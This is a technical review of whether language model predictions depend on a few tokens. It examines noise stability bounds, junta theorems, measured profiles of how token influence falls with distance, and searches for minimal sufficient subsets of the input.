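High stability implies that little weight sits at high degrees, and the proof is short. Let $W_{\geq T}$ be the weight at degree T or higher and $\lVert f\rVert_2^2$ the total weight, which equals the average squared output. Noise multiplies the weight below degree T by at most 1, and the weight from T upwards by at most $\rho^T$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) \leq \lVert f\rVert_2^2 - (1-\rho^T)\,W_{\geq T}$$

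Suppose the stability is at least (1 − δ) times the total weight. Rearranging shows that the share of weight at degree T or higher is at most $\delta/(1-\rho^T)$. This share is at most ε, for any ε above δ, as soon as

$$T \geq \frac{\log(1-\delta/\varepsilon)}{\log\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is log 0.8 / log 0.9, or about 2.1. The smallest whole number that qualifies is 3, so at most 5 percent of the weight has degree 3 or higher. Haris and colleagues prove this form in their appendix. In their main text, the logarithm has base 1/ρ, which reverses the sign, so the condition becomes T ≥ −2.1, which every degree meets.

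A function can also look very stable simply because its output hardly changes with its input. The total weight in the example includes degree 0, which is the square of the average output and is unaffected by noise. The remaining weight falls by at least a tenth at ρ = 0.9, so if the total falls by only 1 percent, the part that varies with the input is at most 10 percent of the total.

### The tail bounds for four models

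Haris and colleagues apply both measures to the models, using inputs of 256 tokens. They give upper bounds on what they call the tail mass, the share of weight at degree 15 or higher.

| Source of the bound | RoBERTa | Gemma | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.043 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Noise stability | 0.02 | 0.0157 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

The sensitivity bound holds because a group of 15 or more variables counts at least 15 times in the total influence. Such groups' share of the total weight is therefore at most a fifteenth of the total influence divided by the total weight. This argument works for influences defined with squares but fails for geometric influence, which uses absolute derivatives. Haris and colleagues do not state which definition they used.

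All eight figures are upper limits. For RoBERTa, one calculation limits the tail to at most 19 percent and the other to at most 2 percent. These limits are compatible, and the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Haris and colleagues call the stability bound the more accurate estimate, but "tighter" would be a better word because they did not measure the tail itself.

Which bound is tighter at a given ρ depends on the function. The majority of many bits has about 14 percent of its weight at degree 15 or higher. With 255 bits, the sensitivity bound on that weight is 85 percent, while the stability bound at ρ = 0.9 is 36 percent. A single bit has no weight at those degrees, and its sensitivity bound of 7 percent is tighter than its stability bound of 13 percent. As ρ approaches 1, the stability bound approaches the sensitivity bound, so with a well-chosen ρ it is never worse.

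Haris and colleagues don't report which ρ they used or what stabilities they measured. Their bounds still reveal something about the outputs, if they follow from the lemma as proved. Let v be the share of the total weight that varies with the input. This part loses at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its weight to noise, so the bound at degree 15 cannot be lower than

$$v\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1-\rho^{15}} > \frac{v}{15}$$

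whatever ρ is. Hence v is less than 15 times the published bound. For GPT-2 this gives less than 0.75 percent, for Gemma less than 24 percent, and for BERT and RoBERTa less than 30 percent. In other words, more than 99 percent of GPT-2's average squared output in this measurement was a constant that did not depend on the text.

That makes the small bounds much less impressive. The interesting question is how the varying part divides between low and high degrees. GPT-2's limit of 0.0005 is always more than a fifteenth of the varying part, and if the varying part were as small as 0.05 percent of the total, all of it could have degree 15 or higher. Subtracting the average output before computing the stability would remove the problem with no extra effort.

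### Why low degree would not be enough

Even if nearly all the weight of a model's output had degree below 15, no known theorem would give a useful limit on the number of tokens. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) states that a function with outputs ±1 and degree at most d is a junta, depending on at most $O(2^d)$ variables. With d = 14 and the hidden constant set to one, that limit is 16,384 variables.

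If a small tail remains, the juntas are even larger. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) states a sharp form of a theorem of Jean Bourgain, under which a ±1 function with a small enough tail from degree k upwards is within error ε of a junta on $(k/\varepsilon)^{Ck}$ variables. With k = 15, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, that is about $4\times10^{32}$ variables.

Probabilities are not ±1, but they are bounded, which helps. Junta theorems do not apply to the scaled sum of 256 bits because it can reach 16. If we shrink it to fit between −1 and 1, its variance drops to 1/256 and a constant approximates it well. *Polynomial bounds for decoupling, with applications* (O'Donnell and Zhao, 2015) proves the best possible result of this type. If a bounded function is far from every junta of a size that depends only on k and the error, its tail above degree k is at least $e^{-O(k^2)}$. A smaller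 tail therefore implies that the function is close to a junta. But for k = 15, again with the constant set to one, the tail would have to be below about $10^{-98}$, and the lowest bound in the table is 0.0005.

### Stability of the test functions

The remaining possibility is that stability picks out few-token dependence in practice, whatever the theorems guarantee. The four test functions show that it doesn't.

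| | Total influence | Noise stability at ρ = 0.9 | Smallest junta with at most 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Majority of 255 | 12.75 | 0.71 | about 230 |
| Address function | 5 | 0.60 | 213 |
| Parity of 8 | 8 | 0.43 | 8 |

The parity depends on only eight bits but has the lowest stability, because flipping any one of them reverses the output. The majority depends on all 255 and comes second, because most elections are not close enough for a few errors to matter. (Its value is the limit for many bits, which O'Donnell gives as $1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\rho$.)

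For the address function, all eight address bits keep their values with probability $0.95^8$, or 0.66. The outputs before and after the noise then come from the same data bit, whose stability is 0.9. If any address bit changes, the outputs come from two unrelated data bits and agree only by chance, which adds nothing to the stability. The function's stability is therefore $0.95^8 \times 0.9$, or 0.60.

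Haris and colleagues derive a result of the same form for a single attention layer. With random weights and very long embeddings, each position attends almost entirely to the token with the highest score. The layer's stability is then ρ times the probability that a position selects the same token in the noisy copy, times a constant that depends on the weights. If each position attends to itself instead, the selection never changes and the stability is ρ times the constant. Both layers read one token per position, but stability is lower when the choice of token depends on the input's content. We would expect that kind of dependence in a model that looks things up.

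Haris and colleagues found a similar case when they trained small transformers on parities of two or three bits, hidden among 10 to 100 bits, with some wrong labels mixed in. These targets are juntas. The untrained model started with high stability, which then fell towards the target's low value of $\rho^k$ for k bits, or 1/8 for three bits at ρ = ½. Stability therefore went down as the model learned to depend on the right few bits. It began to fall before the validation loss did, and they suggest using it as an early sign of generalisation.

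Low stability can still rule out some kinds of few-token dependence. A k-junta of bits has degree at most k, so it keeps at least $\rho^k$ of its weight. At ρ = 0.9, a function of bits that keeps less than 35 percent of its weight cannot be a 10-junta. A similar lower bound holds when the bits that matter vary with the input. If some set of nine bits settles the output on each input, the noise leaves all nine unchanged with probability $0.95^9$, or 0.63, so the outputs agree on at least 63 percent of pairs and the stability is at least 0.26. But high stability does not establish either kind of few-token dependence, as the majority function shows.

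### Rotating the inputs

Another weakness of the Gaussian version is that, for every ρ, a function of one input can have the same stability as a function of all 256. Rotating a Gaussian input does not change its distribution, and the same rotation turns the noisy copy into a noisy copy of the rotated input. Rotating a function's inputs therefore leaves its stability unchanged. A rotation turns the single variable $x_1$ into the scaled sum of all 256 inputs, so both have stability ρ.

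Geometric influence separates the two, with totals of 1 and 16, because it depends on the choice of axes. Haris and colleagues gave up this dependence, which makes it possible to count tokens, when they moved from geometric influence to Gaussian noise stability.

The same holds for yes-or-no outputs. The sign of $x_1$ and the sign of the scaled sum both have stability 0.71 at ρ = 0.9. By a theorem of Christer Borell that O'Donnell presents, this is the highest stability possible for any function of Gaussian inputs that outputs yes and no equally often. So even the maximum stability could come from a model that depends on one coordinate or on the average of all of them.

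### Majority is stablest

The situation is better for bits, where a function that depends on a single variable is more stable under noise than the majority function. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* notes that, among functions that return +1 and −1 equally often, only those that copy or reverse one bit reach the maximum stability, which is ρ.

Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved what happens when no variable stands out. If the output lies between −1 and 1 and averages 0, and every influence is at most τ, then

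$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) \leq \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho + \epsilon$$

where ϵ goes to 0 as τ does. The first term is the stability of the majority of many bits, 0.71 at ρ = 0.9, and the theorem's name is "majority is stablest". Turned round, it is a partial defence of noise stability: a balanced function that scores clearly above 0.71 must have at least one influential variable. The majority of three, at 0.86, is an example. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) adds that a function without influential variables can come close to 0.71 only if it is close to a weighted majority.

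This is evidence of one influential variable, but the function may depend on all the others as well. The theorem gives no information when the stability is below 0.71, as it is for both the parity and the address function. The output also has to use its full range. The plain mean of 256 bits has a stability of 0.9/256, in line with the theorem. Dividing by the variance raises the stability to 0.9, but the rescaled output can reach 16, so the theorem no longer applies. To apply the theorem to a language model, one would have to convert the output to a yes-or-no value that is yes about half the time, such as whether the most likely next token belongs to a fixed half of the vocabulary.

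Mossel and colleagues prove their results for any finite alphabet, so they allow a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their noise keeps each token with probability ρ and otherwise redraws it from the distribution at its position. But the results require the positions to be independent, and the tokens in a text are not. Replacing a tenth of the tokens in real text at random usually produces nonsense, so a change in the output may show only that the model reacts to nonsense.

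### Training for stability

Haris and colleagues also use noise stability as a regulariser, an extra term in training that rewards a model for giving similar probabilities on an input and on a noisy copy. It requires one more forward pass per step. On addition modulo 113, a two-layer transformer generalised after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500, and they report a similar gain on the hidden parities. On next-token prediction, a four-layer model reached 70 percent accuracy within 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. This language model was tiny, with embeddings of 30 numbers, a vocabulary of 500 tokens, inputs of 20 tokens and 1,000 training examples. All runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much of the gain was luck. The noise was milder than the stated ρ suggests, because the regulariser keeps each token with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and redraws the others at random. At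 the ρ of 0.05 used for the parities, about 76 percent of the bits stay unchanged, compared with 52.5 percent under the definition for bits given above. The term also rewards confidence as well as stability, since a model that always gives the same answer with certainty gets the highest possible score. The faster training may be useful, but it is not evidence that the trained models depend on few tokens.

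## How a token's influence falls with its distance from the prediction

Noise stability is a single number for a whole input, so it cannot show which part of the text a prediction depends on. Researchers can measure this by changing one token at a time, recording how much the prediction changes, and sorting the results by the token's distance from the prediction to get a distance profile. They have measured such profiles with gradients and by replacing words. In nearly all of them, nearby tokens have the most influence, but distant tokens together have much more than one would expect if five to ten tokens dominated.

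### Gradients by distance

In physics and engineering, a Green's function gives the response at one point to a small disturbance at another. *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* (2026) applies this idea to language models. The disturbance is a small shift in one token's embedding, and the response is the change in the next-token prediction. The models were Pythia, a family of open models made for research, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Divided by its value for the most recent token, the median sensitivity roughly follows

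$$G(r) = \gamma + \beta\,(r+1)^{-p}$$

Here r is 0 for the most recent token, 1 for the one before it, and so on. The exponent p lies between about 0.7 and 0.9, and γ is a constant floor.

This power law fits the data much better than an exponential, and the difference matters most for distant tokens. With an exponent of 0.85, the second token back has 45 percent less influence than the first, the fourth has 45 percent less than the second, and the twentieth has 8 percent of the influence of the first. An exponential that lost 45 percent at every step would leave the twentieth token with about 0.001 percent.

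Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, found an even slower decay, with exponents of about one half to two thirds. They tested 16 transformers, mostly Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, on documents of up to 2,048 tokens. For each prediction, they took the gradient of the log-probability of the token that actually came next and scaled the profile to sum to 1, which keeps uncertain predictions from dominating the average.

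Influence fell more slowly in larger models. Between a fifth and a third of the influence came from more than 512 tokens back, too far to measure with 256-token inputs. Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of language model without attention, showed the same slow decay, so attention cannot be the only cause.

When Maiorca and colleagues measured each token's effect on all output scores at once, the most recent token accounted for between 22 and 48 percent of the total, depending on the model. A pure power law with their exponents would give it only a few percent. The influence is better described as a tall spike at the last token, followed by a long, slowly falling tail.

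### What a power law implies for 256 tokens

Suppose that influence is proportional to $d^{-p}$, where d is 1 for the most recent token and 256 for the first. The nearest n tokens then hold a share of

$$\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{n} d^{-p}}{\sum_{d=1}^{256} d^{-p}}$$

For p = 0.85 the denominator is 9.22, so the nearest token holds 1/9.22 of the influence, or 11 percent. The nearest ten tokens hold 37 percent, and the nearest 170 hold 90 percent. The table also gives results for the two ends of Maiorca and colleagues' range. In the last column, the nearest token holds 35 percent of the influence and the rest follows a power law.

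| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.67 | p = 0.85 | Nearest token 35%, rest p = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the nearest token | 3% | 6% | 11% | 35% |
| Share of the nearest ten | 16% | 25% | 37% | 48% |
| Tokens with at least a tenth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 153 | 88 | 42 | 8 |
| Tokens for 90% of the total | 210 | 195 | 170 | 171 |

Haris and colleagues reported five tokens with a tenth of the influence each, and none of these profiles shows that pattern. The last column comes closest when measured by participation ratio, which is 8, but it still takes 171 tokens to account for 90 percent of the influence.

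The floor γ makes the real profile flatter than the pure power law. Even a floor of 1 percent of β would account for 22 percent of the total influence over 256 tokens and lower the nearest token's share from 11 to 9 percent.

Longer inputs also spread the influence over more tokens. With an exponent below 1, the sum in the denominator keeps growing as the text gets longer, so no fixed number of recent tokens can account for 90 percent of the influence in texts of every length. For p = 0.85 and a text of 2,048 tokens, reaching 90 percent takes about the 1,250 most recent tokens. If influence fell exponentially with distance, the number needed would level off as texts got longer.

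### Does training produce the power law?

*How Token Influence Decays with Distance* reports no power law in randomly initialised models, which suggests that models acquire the power law in training. However, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026), which also used Pythia and Qwen2.5, found a power law in untrained models too.

Xiang gave a model two different prompts, sometimes differing in a single word, and followed both with the same human-written text. Any difference between the model's activations on that text must come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers, this difference shrank as a power of the distance from the prompt, with an exponent of about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. At 1,024 tokens after the prompt, the difference would therefore be 5 to 10 percent of its size at 16 tokens in a trained model, and 13 to 44 percent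 in an untrained one.

The two results may be compatible, because the text also gets longer as the prediction moves away from Xiang's prompt. Attention in an untrained model is nearly uniform, so at a prediction with 1,000 tokens before it, each token gets about a thousandth of the attention and the distance profile is roughly flat. But a 20-token prompt's share of the attention still falls as the text grows, from 20/36 after 16 more tokens to 20/1,044 after 1,024. The prompt's influence falls more slowly than its share of attention, because later tokens also carry information about the prompt.

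Even the flat profile is a simplification. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a U-shaped profile for untrained transformers, in which tokens at both ends of the text have more influence than those in the middle. *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reports that its predicted profiles closely match the influence measured in pretrained models.

### Replacing words

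Replacing whole words avoids the unrealistic small shifts behind a gradient, but the result depends on the replacement.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped single words in 600-word passages, each for one of the five most probable alternatives in that context. They measured how much each unit in the model changed at later positions, and called the pattern of change over distance an integration window. In GPT-2, the best fit combined an exponential, which falls quickly, with a power law, which accounts for the tail. In the last layer, the power law had an exponent of 0.51 and contributed 20 times as much to the total as the exponential. LLaMA and RoBERTa gave similar results, though in RoBERTa the words before and after had equal influence.

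They also found that influence in later layers dropped at sentence boundaries, even though they had removed all punctuation and capital letters. A word ten tokens back therefore mattered more if it was in the same sentence than if it was in the previous one, and a profile by distance alone averages the two cases.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured the effect on the prediction itself. They chose a content word as the target, replaced certain tokens among the d before it with line breaks (for example, every preposition), and recorded how much the target's probability fell.

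In Meta's OPT-1.3B, the drop was 0.064 for the nearest five tokens and 0.095 for the nearest 60, and it stayed level from there to 105. The nearest five tokens therefore accounted for about two thirds of the drop. In GPT-2, the drop hardly changed with the size of the window. In Llama-3.2-1B, it shrank from 0.017 at 10 tokens to 0.006 at 100, even though the wider window contained more replaced words, but the decrease was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

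Dangal and Shakya conclude that OPT depends specifically on prepositions, and more so at longer distances. They base this on a comparison between replacing prepositions and replacing the same number of random content words. Replacing content words did more damage in the five-token window (0.126 against 0.064), but less in most windows of 30 tokens or more.

This could be an effect of distance alone. The experiment replaces all the prepositions in the window, so even the widest window includes those right next to the target. If the content words come from the same window, their average distance from the target grows as the window widens, so the damage will shrink. Choosing content words at the same distances as the prepositions would show whether distance alone explains the result.

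The effect sizes are also uncertain, because repeat runs with identical settings gave estimates that differed by up to a factor of two, and because a line break itself carries information, since it often marks the end of a paragraph. The experiment supports the claim that the nearest few tokens matter a great deal, but it is too noisy to establish how influence falls off at longer distances.

Attention weights seem to take less computation than gradients to show how influence falls with distance, but a token that receives more attention does not necessarily contribute more to the answer. The two measures appear to agree well. In GPT-2, Dangal and Shakya found that the average attention weight was 92 percent lower at a distance of 80 tokens than at 5, and a power law with exponent 0.85 predicts a drop of 91 percent. But when they artificially raised the attention to articles, prepositions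 and punctuation by 16 to 24 percent, predictions did not improve overall in any of four models.

### The same profile on scrambled text

*How Token Influence Decays with Distance* found that the power law persisted after the tokens were shuffled, although the models could then no longer predict well. The average profile must therefore mostly reflect how the trained model weights positions, since it cannot come from the text's grammar or meaning.

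Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found the same with another method. They moved a ten-word window across a text, so every word appeared once at each of the ten positions. At each layer they computed conductance, which adds up derivatives as the input's embeddings grow from zero to their actual values, and so takes account of more than the slope at a single point. Across GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the positional profiles for eight natural texts and a scrambled one had correlations above 0.99.

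The last two of the ten words held roughly 30 to 40 percent of the conductance in the early layers. A power law with exponent 0.85 over ten words would give them 46 percent. In the final layer, nearly all the conductance came from the last word's position. The other nine words may still matter, because attention has by then brought their information to that position.

Rahimi and colleagues also found that the profile depends on the type of word, which an average over all words hides. Words such as "the" and "of" had more of their influence when they were close to the prediction, while nouns and verbs had more of theirs at the start of the window.

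Maiorca and colleagues removed the effect of position and found that which tokens matter still depends on the text. They added up each token's influence on all later predictions, ranked the tokens, and corrected the ranks for each token's position in the document. One model's ranking then had a correlation of 0.77 with the average ranking from the other models on the same document, and only 0.03 with the ranking for a different document. The models therefore largely agreed on which tokens were important in a given text. But a rank correlation does not measure how much more important those tokens were than the rest, so this agreement is not evidence that only a few tokens matter.

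### Average and worst-case influence

The average influence of distant text can be small either because that text never matters much or because it matters a great deal on only a few inputs. Sheriff (2026), in *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing*, measured both the average and the upper end of the range.

A masked diffusion model generates text by starting with hidden tokens and filling in several at a time, using the visible tokens on both sides. Sheriff chose one hidden token, kept the visible tokens within a distance d of it, and replaced the rest with tokens from an unrelated text. The effect of the replacement is the total variation distance between the model's predictions for the hidden token before and after. This distance is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others, from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions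 with no tokens in common.

The average effect fell roughly exponentially with distance d. At first it took about 26 tokens to shrink to 37 percent of its size, and further out it took about 81. The 95th percentile fell much more slowly, from 0.999 at d = 1 to 0.72 at d = 64, so in one case out of twenty, text more than 64 tokens away determined where at least 72 percent of the probability went.

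The exponential fit does not contradict the power laws found with gradients. Sheriff measured distances only up to 64 tokens, and a power law fitted the averages nearly as well, explaining 96.6 percent of their variation compared with 98.9 percent for the exponential. The average may not have become small even at 64 tokens, where the fitted curve, $e^{-d/81}$, is still 0.45. However, Sheriff does not list the averages, and the fit may overstate them at that distance.

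Sheriff's test also replaces all the distant text at once, so a large effect could come from a single name or from a change of topic that involves hundreds of words. (Minimal context length, a related measure, removes the distant tokens instead of replacing them.)

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar decline with distance in written-out reasoning. The paper measures how suppressing one step of a model's reasoning changes the model's predictions for later steps. More than 91 percent of neighbouring steps showed an effect above a small threshold. For steps at least 11 apart, the share was 17 to 26 percent, depending on how the model was trained.

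Dangal and Shakya also tested predictions that depend on a distant token. The text stated four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to pick the name that matched one of the facts. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back and a competing fact closer to the question, OPT-1.3B ranked the correct name above the other three in 84 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent by chance. In this task, the content of the question mattered more than the distance. Such predictions add very little to a distance profile averaged over ordinary text, because the relevant name would be at a different distance each time.

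### Five to ten tokens, or 170?

Haris and colleagues found five to ten dominant tokens, yet the distance profiles have long tails. Differences between models cannot fully explain this, because Haris and colleagues tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are among the models with long tails in Skrill and Norman-Haignere's study. The choice of output could explain more. Skrill and Norman-Haignere measured units inside the model, Maiorca and colleagues measured the probability of the correct next token, and Haris and colleagues do not specify what they measured.

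Part of the gap could come from the first token of the text, which Haris and colleagues found to be one of the two most influential. Its influence appears as a peak at position 1 in a profile by position. A profile by distance that combines many predictions spreads this influence over the whole tail, because the first token may be 10 tokens from one prediction and 200 from another. The last token is always at the same distance, so its peak remains.

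The same happens to any important word whose position varies. In a hypothetical model, exactly five tokens determine each prediction, each with a fifth of the influence, and a token's chance of being one of the five falls with distance as a power law with exponent 0.85. The average influence profile would follow the same power law, and it would take 170 tokens to account for 90 percent of the total influence in that profile.

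The medians rule out this extreme case. In the imagined model, the second token back would be among the five in only 30 percent of predictions, and more distant tokens even less often, so the median influence would be zero for every token except the nearest. The measured medians instead fall slowly, so a distant token has some influence in at least half of the cases.

But medians also hide rare, strong influences. In the address function, each data bit decides the output on one input in 256, so its median influence is zero, even though the output always equals one of the data bits. A language model could similarly have weak influence from many tokens on every prediction, plus strong influence from a few tokens whose positions change from text to text. Sorting the tokens by influence within each prediction before averaging would measure both, because it would average influences of the same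 rank, wherever the tokens occurred.

The spikes would not have to be very tall. Five tokens added to a power-law background with exponent 0.85 would each hold a tenth of the total influence if each had 1.84 times the influence of the nearest background token. Haris and colleagues' rule would count all five, but it would still take more than 100 tokens to account for 90 percent of the influence on that one prediction.

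## Removing tokens until the output changes

The most direct way to find out how few tokens a prediction needs is to remove tokens until the prediction changes. A set of tokens is a sufficient subset if the model still gives (nearly) the same output when the input keeps only those tokens. A token is necessary if removing it alone changes the output.

The two can give very different results when a text repeats information. Suppose a report states a company's profit in a table and again in its summary, and we ask a model for the profit. Changing one mention at a time gives both a score of zero because neither is necessary, even though either one is sufficient together with the question.

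The parity of eight bits is the reverse case, since every bit is necessary and a subset is sufficient only if it contains all eight. If adding tokens to a sufficient subset never made it insufficient, the necessary tokens would be exactly those shared by all sufficient subsets. Those subsets may share few tokens or none, so a count of necessary tokens can be far too low, and may be zero even when the answer comes straight from the text.

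### Facts that appear more than once

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much repetition matters. They gave models six pages of a long document and asked about a fact that appears in them more than once. They then covered either the source that a benchmark lists for the answer or every passage they had found that states the fact. The table gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct after the covering.

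| | Listed source covered | All known copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

Covering every copy of the fact in question shows that GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, depends on it in at least four cases out of ten. The true share may be higher, because the value sometimes remained visible in a figure or a logo. Someone who covered only the listed source would conclude that the model hardly ever depends on the fact. Covering random lines of the same area changed only 4 to 10 percent of the answers, so the grey boxes themselves had little effect. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model.

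For about a fifth of the questions that Yuan and colleagues checked in MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of long PDFs, the fact needed to answer also appeared outside the listed source. They point out that covering every copy does not show which one the model used.

### Backward deletion

A text of 256 tokens has $2^{256}$ subsets, too many to try, so researchers use greedy searches, which make the best single change at each step.

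*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses a version called input reduction. At each step, the method removes the word whose loss would lower the probability of the model's answer the least, and it stops when the next removal would change the answer. It estimates these drops from gradients, which avoids running the model once per word, and keeps up to five candidate inputs at each step to search for the shortest result.

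The models, which predate today's language models, answered questions about a paragraph or a picture, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. On average, 2.3 words remained for both kinds of question, and 1.5 words of the second sentence remained in the judgment task. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78 to 91 percent.

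These counts understate how much input the model still had, because the paragraph or picture stayed complete throughout. People also understood very little from the remaining words. Their score on questions about paragraphs fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when the questions were shortened.

Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, since training had not taught the models to be unsure about fragments. After they trained the models to be unsure about the reduced texts, the average length of reduced questions about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. The number of words left therefore partly measures how a model handles fragments.

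Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a more thorough search, which also deals with redundancy.

1. Mask the token whose masking lowers the model's score for its answer the least. Repeat until no tokens are left, and record the order.
2. Start from the fully masked text and restore tokens in reverse order until the score reaches a chosen threshold. The restored tokens form a sufficient subset.
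3. Mask this subset permanently and repeat the first two steps on the other tokens. Stop when they can no longer reach the threshold.

The first step continues until every token is masked, because the score can fall below the threshold and recover later. For 256 tokens, this takes 256 + 255 + … + 1 = 32,896 runs of the model. Masking any one token in the resulting subset would take the score below the threshold, but a smaller sufficient subset may exist.

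In one beer review, the search found three separate groups of words, each enough by itself for the model to predict a high aroma rating. In the profit example, it would find only one of the two sufficient subsets, because both include the question, which the search masks after finding the first. Keeping the question fixed and searching only the report avoids this problem.

### Forward selection

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, added tokens instead of removing them. They started with none, tried each token of the text, and added the one that most raised the probability of the word they wanted to explain. They repeated this until that word became the model's most likely prediction. To predict "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court case, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the".

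Forward selection takes less computation when the sufficient subset is small. Finding ten tokens out of 256 takes 2,515 runs, all on very short texts. But it can miss tokens that matter only in combination. If the output is the parity of eight bits, it is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when seven of them are known, so the first seven steps provide no basis for choosing one bit over another. Backward deletion avoids this problem because removing an irrelevant bit changes nothing, while removing a relevant one reduces the prediction to chance. Carter and colleagues prefer backward deletion because it accounts for such interactions.

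The language examples were easier than parity. In one set of prompts, someone flies to a country, an irrelevant sentence follows, and the text then leads up to the name of the country's capital. On these prompts, forward selection found subsets that averaged 7.1 tokens and were about 1.2 times as long as the smallest possible ones, judging by the 40 cases that Vafa and colleagues could search exhaustively. Vafa and colleagues also used 107 passages from Lambada, a collection in which people need the wider context to guess the last word.

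The table gives the average number of tokens needed, including results for two other ways of choosing which token to add next.

| | Prompts with a template | Lambada passages |
|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Most attention, averaged over all layers | 14.5 | 48.7 |
| Longest gradient | 22.5 | 60.2 |

The last row bears directly on the five to ten dominant tokens that Haris and colleagues found with gradients. Adding tokens in order of gradient length, GPT-2 needed an average of 60 of them before it predicted the last word of a Lambada passage, more than three times as many as with forward selection. The five or ten tokens with the longest gradients were therefore often not sufficient, and much smaller sufficient subsets existed that the gradients did not identify. (Forward selection does have an advantage here, because it directly optimises the quantity being compared.)

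### Searches on current models

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applies delta debugging, a method programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. The method cuts the text into pieces and tests each piece alone, then tests the text without each piece. If none of these shorter versions preserves the behavior being tested, it cuts the text into smaller pieces and tries again.

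Their text was a 1,749-character worked example that shows a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, the search removed an average of 65 percent of the characters, and the models still produced the right formulas for two test inputs. The share removed ranged from 38 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, which left 222 characters. The search tended to keep labels and formulas and remove ordinary prose.

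This is a single example that repeats its format several times, so it probably contains more redundancy than most texts. On average, the search removed 86 percent of the tokens for Llama-3.3-70B but only 52 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model may be better at guessing the format from fragments, which would make its sufficient subset smaller even if it used more of the text when given all of it.

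Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, used backward deletion on the written-out reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recalculated the importance of every remaining token after each deletion, so a second mention of a number gained importance once the first was gone. Equations and mathematical symbols survived longest, while pronouns and similar references were deleted early. They also trained weaker models on the shortened reasoning, and these did better than models trained on reasoning that other methods had cut to the same length, which suggests that the search keeps useful tokens. However, the search ranks tokens rather than counting how many drive the output, and they warn that the ranking does not causally explain the model's computation.

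Other recent work removes much less or uses larger units. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) reports that most models performed about as well on four tasks without the 20 percent of prompt tokens that had the lowest importance scores. This is evidence of redundancy, but keeping 80 percent of a text is very different from keeping 4 percent (10 tokens out of 256). *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) applies sufficiency to whole worked examples. A set of examples is sufficient if including it in the prompt lets the model answer the remaining ones correctly.

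### Minimal context length

The search becomes much simpler if it considers only the most recent tokens. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, define the minimal context length (MCL) as the smallest number of recent tokens from which a model predicts the correct next token with confidence. If t is the token that actually comes next and $p_\ell$ gives the model's probabilities after reading only the last ℓ tokens, then

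$$\mathrm{MCL} = \min\left\{\ell : p_\ell(t) - \max_{u\neq t} p_\ell(u) \geq 0.2\right\}$$

In other words, the correct token must have a lead of at least 20 percentage points over every other token.

The study tested LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B on six collections of text. Three contained shorter texts (news, Wikipedia articles and Reddit stories), cut to 1,000 tokens. The other three contained government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, with 6,000 to 7,000 tokens before each prediction. The study took 100 documents from each collection and 100 predictions from each document, and kept only those predictions that were correct and confident with the full text. The search started with the last 32 tokens and added 16 at a time, or 64 for the long documents.

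For 75 to 80 percent of sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. The paper elsewhere reports about 80 to 90 percent, but its detailed results for LLaMA-3-8B on government reports match the lower figure. The same pattern appeared in seven other languages, in code and mathematics, in smaller Llama models, and with required leads of 5 and 10 points.

In a text of 6,000 tokens, 96 tokens are only 1.6 percent. The result is good evidence that language models can make most of their easy predictions from nearby text alone, but it does not show how few tokens they need.

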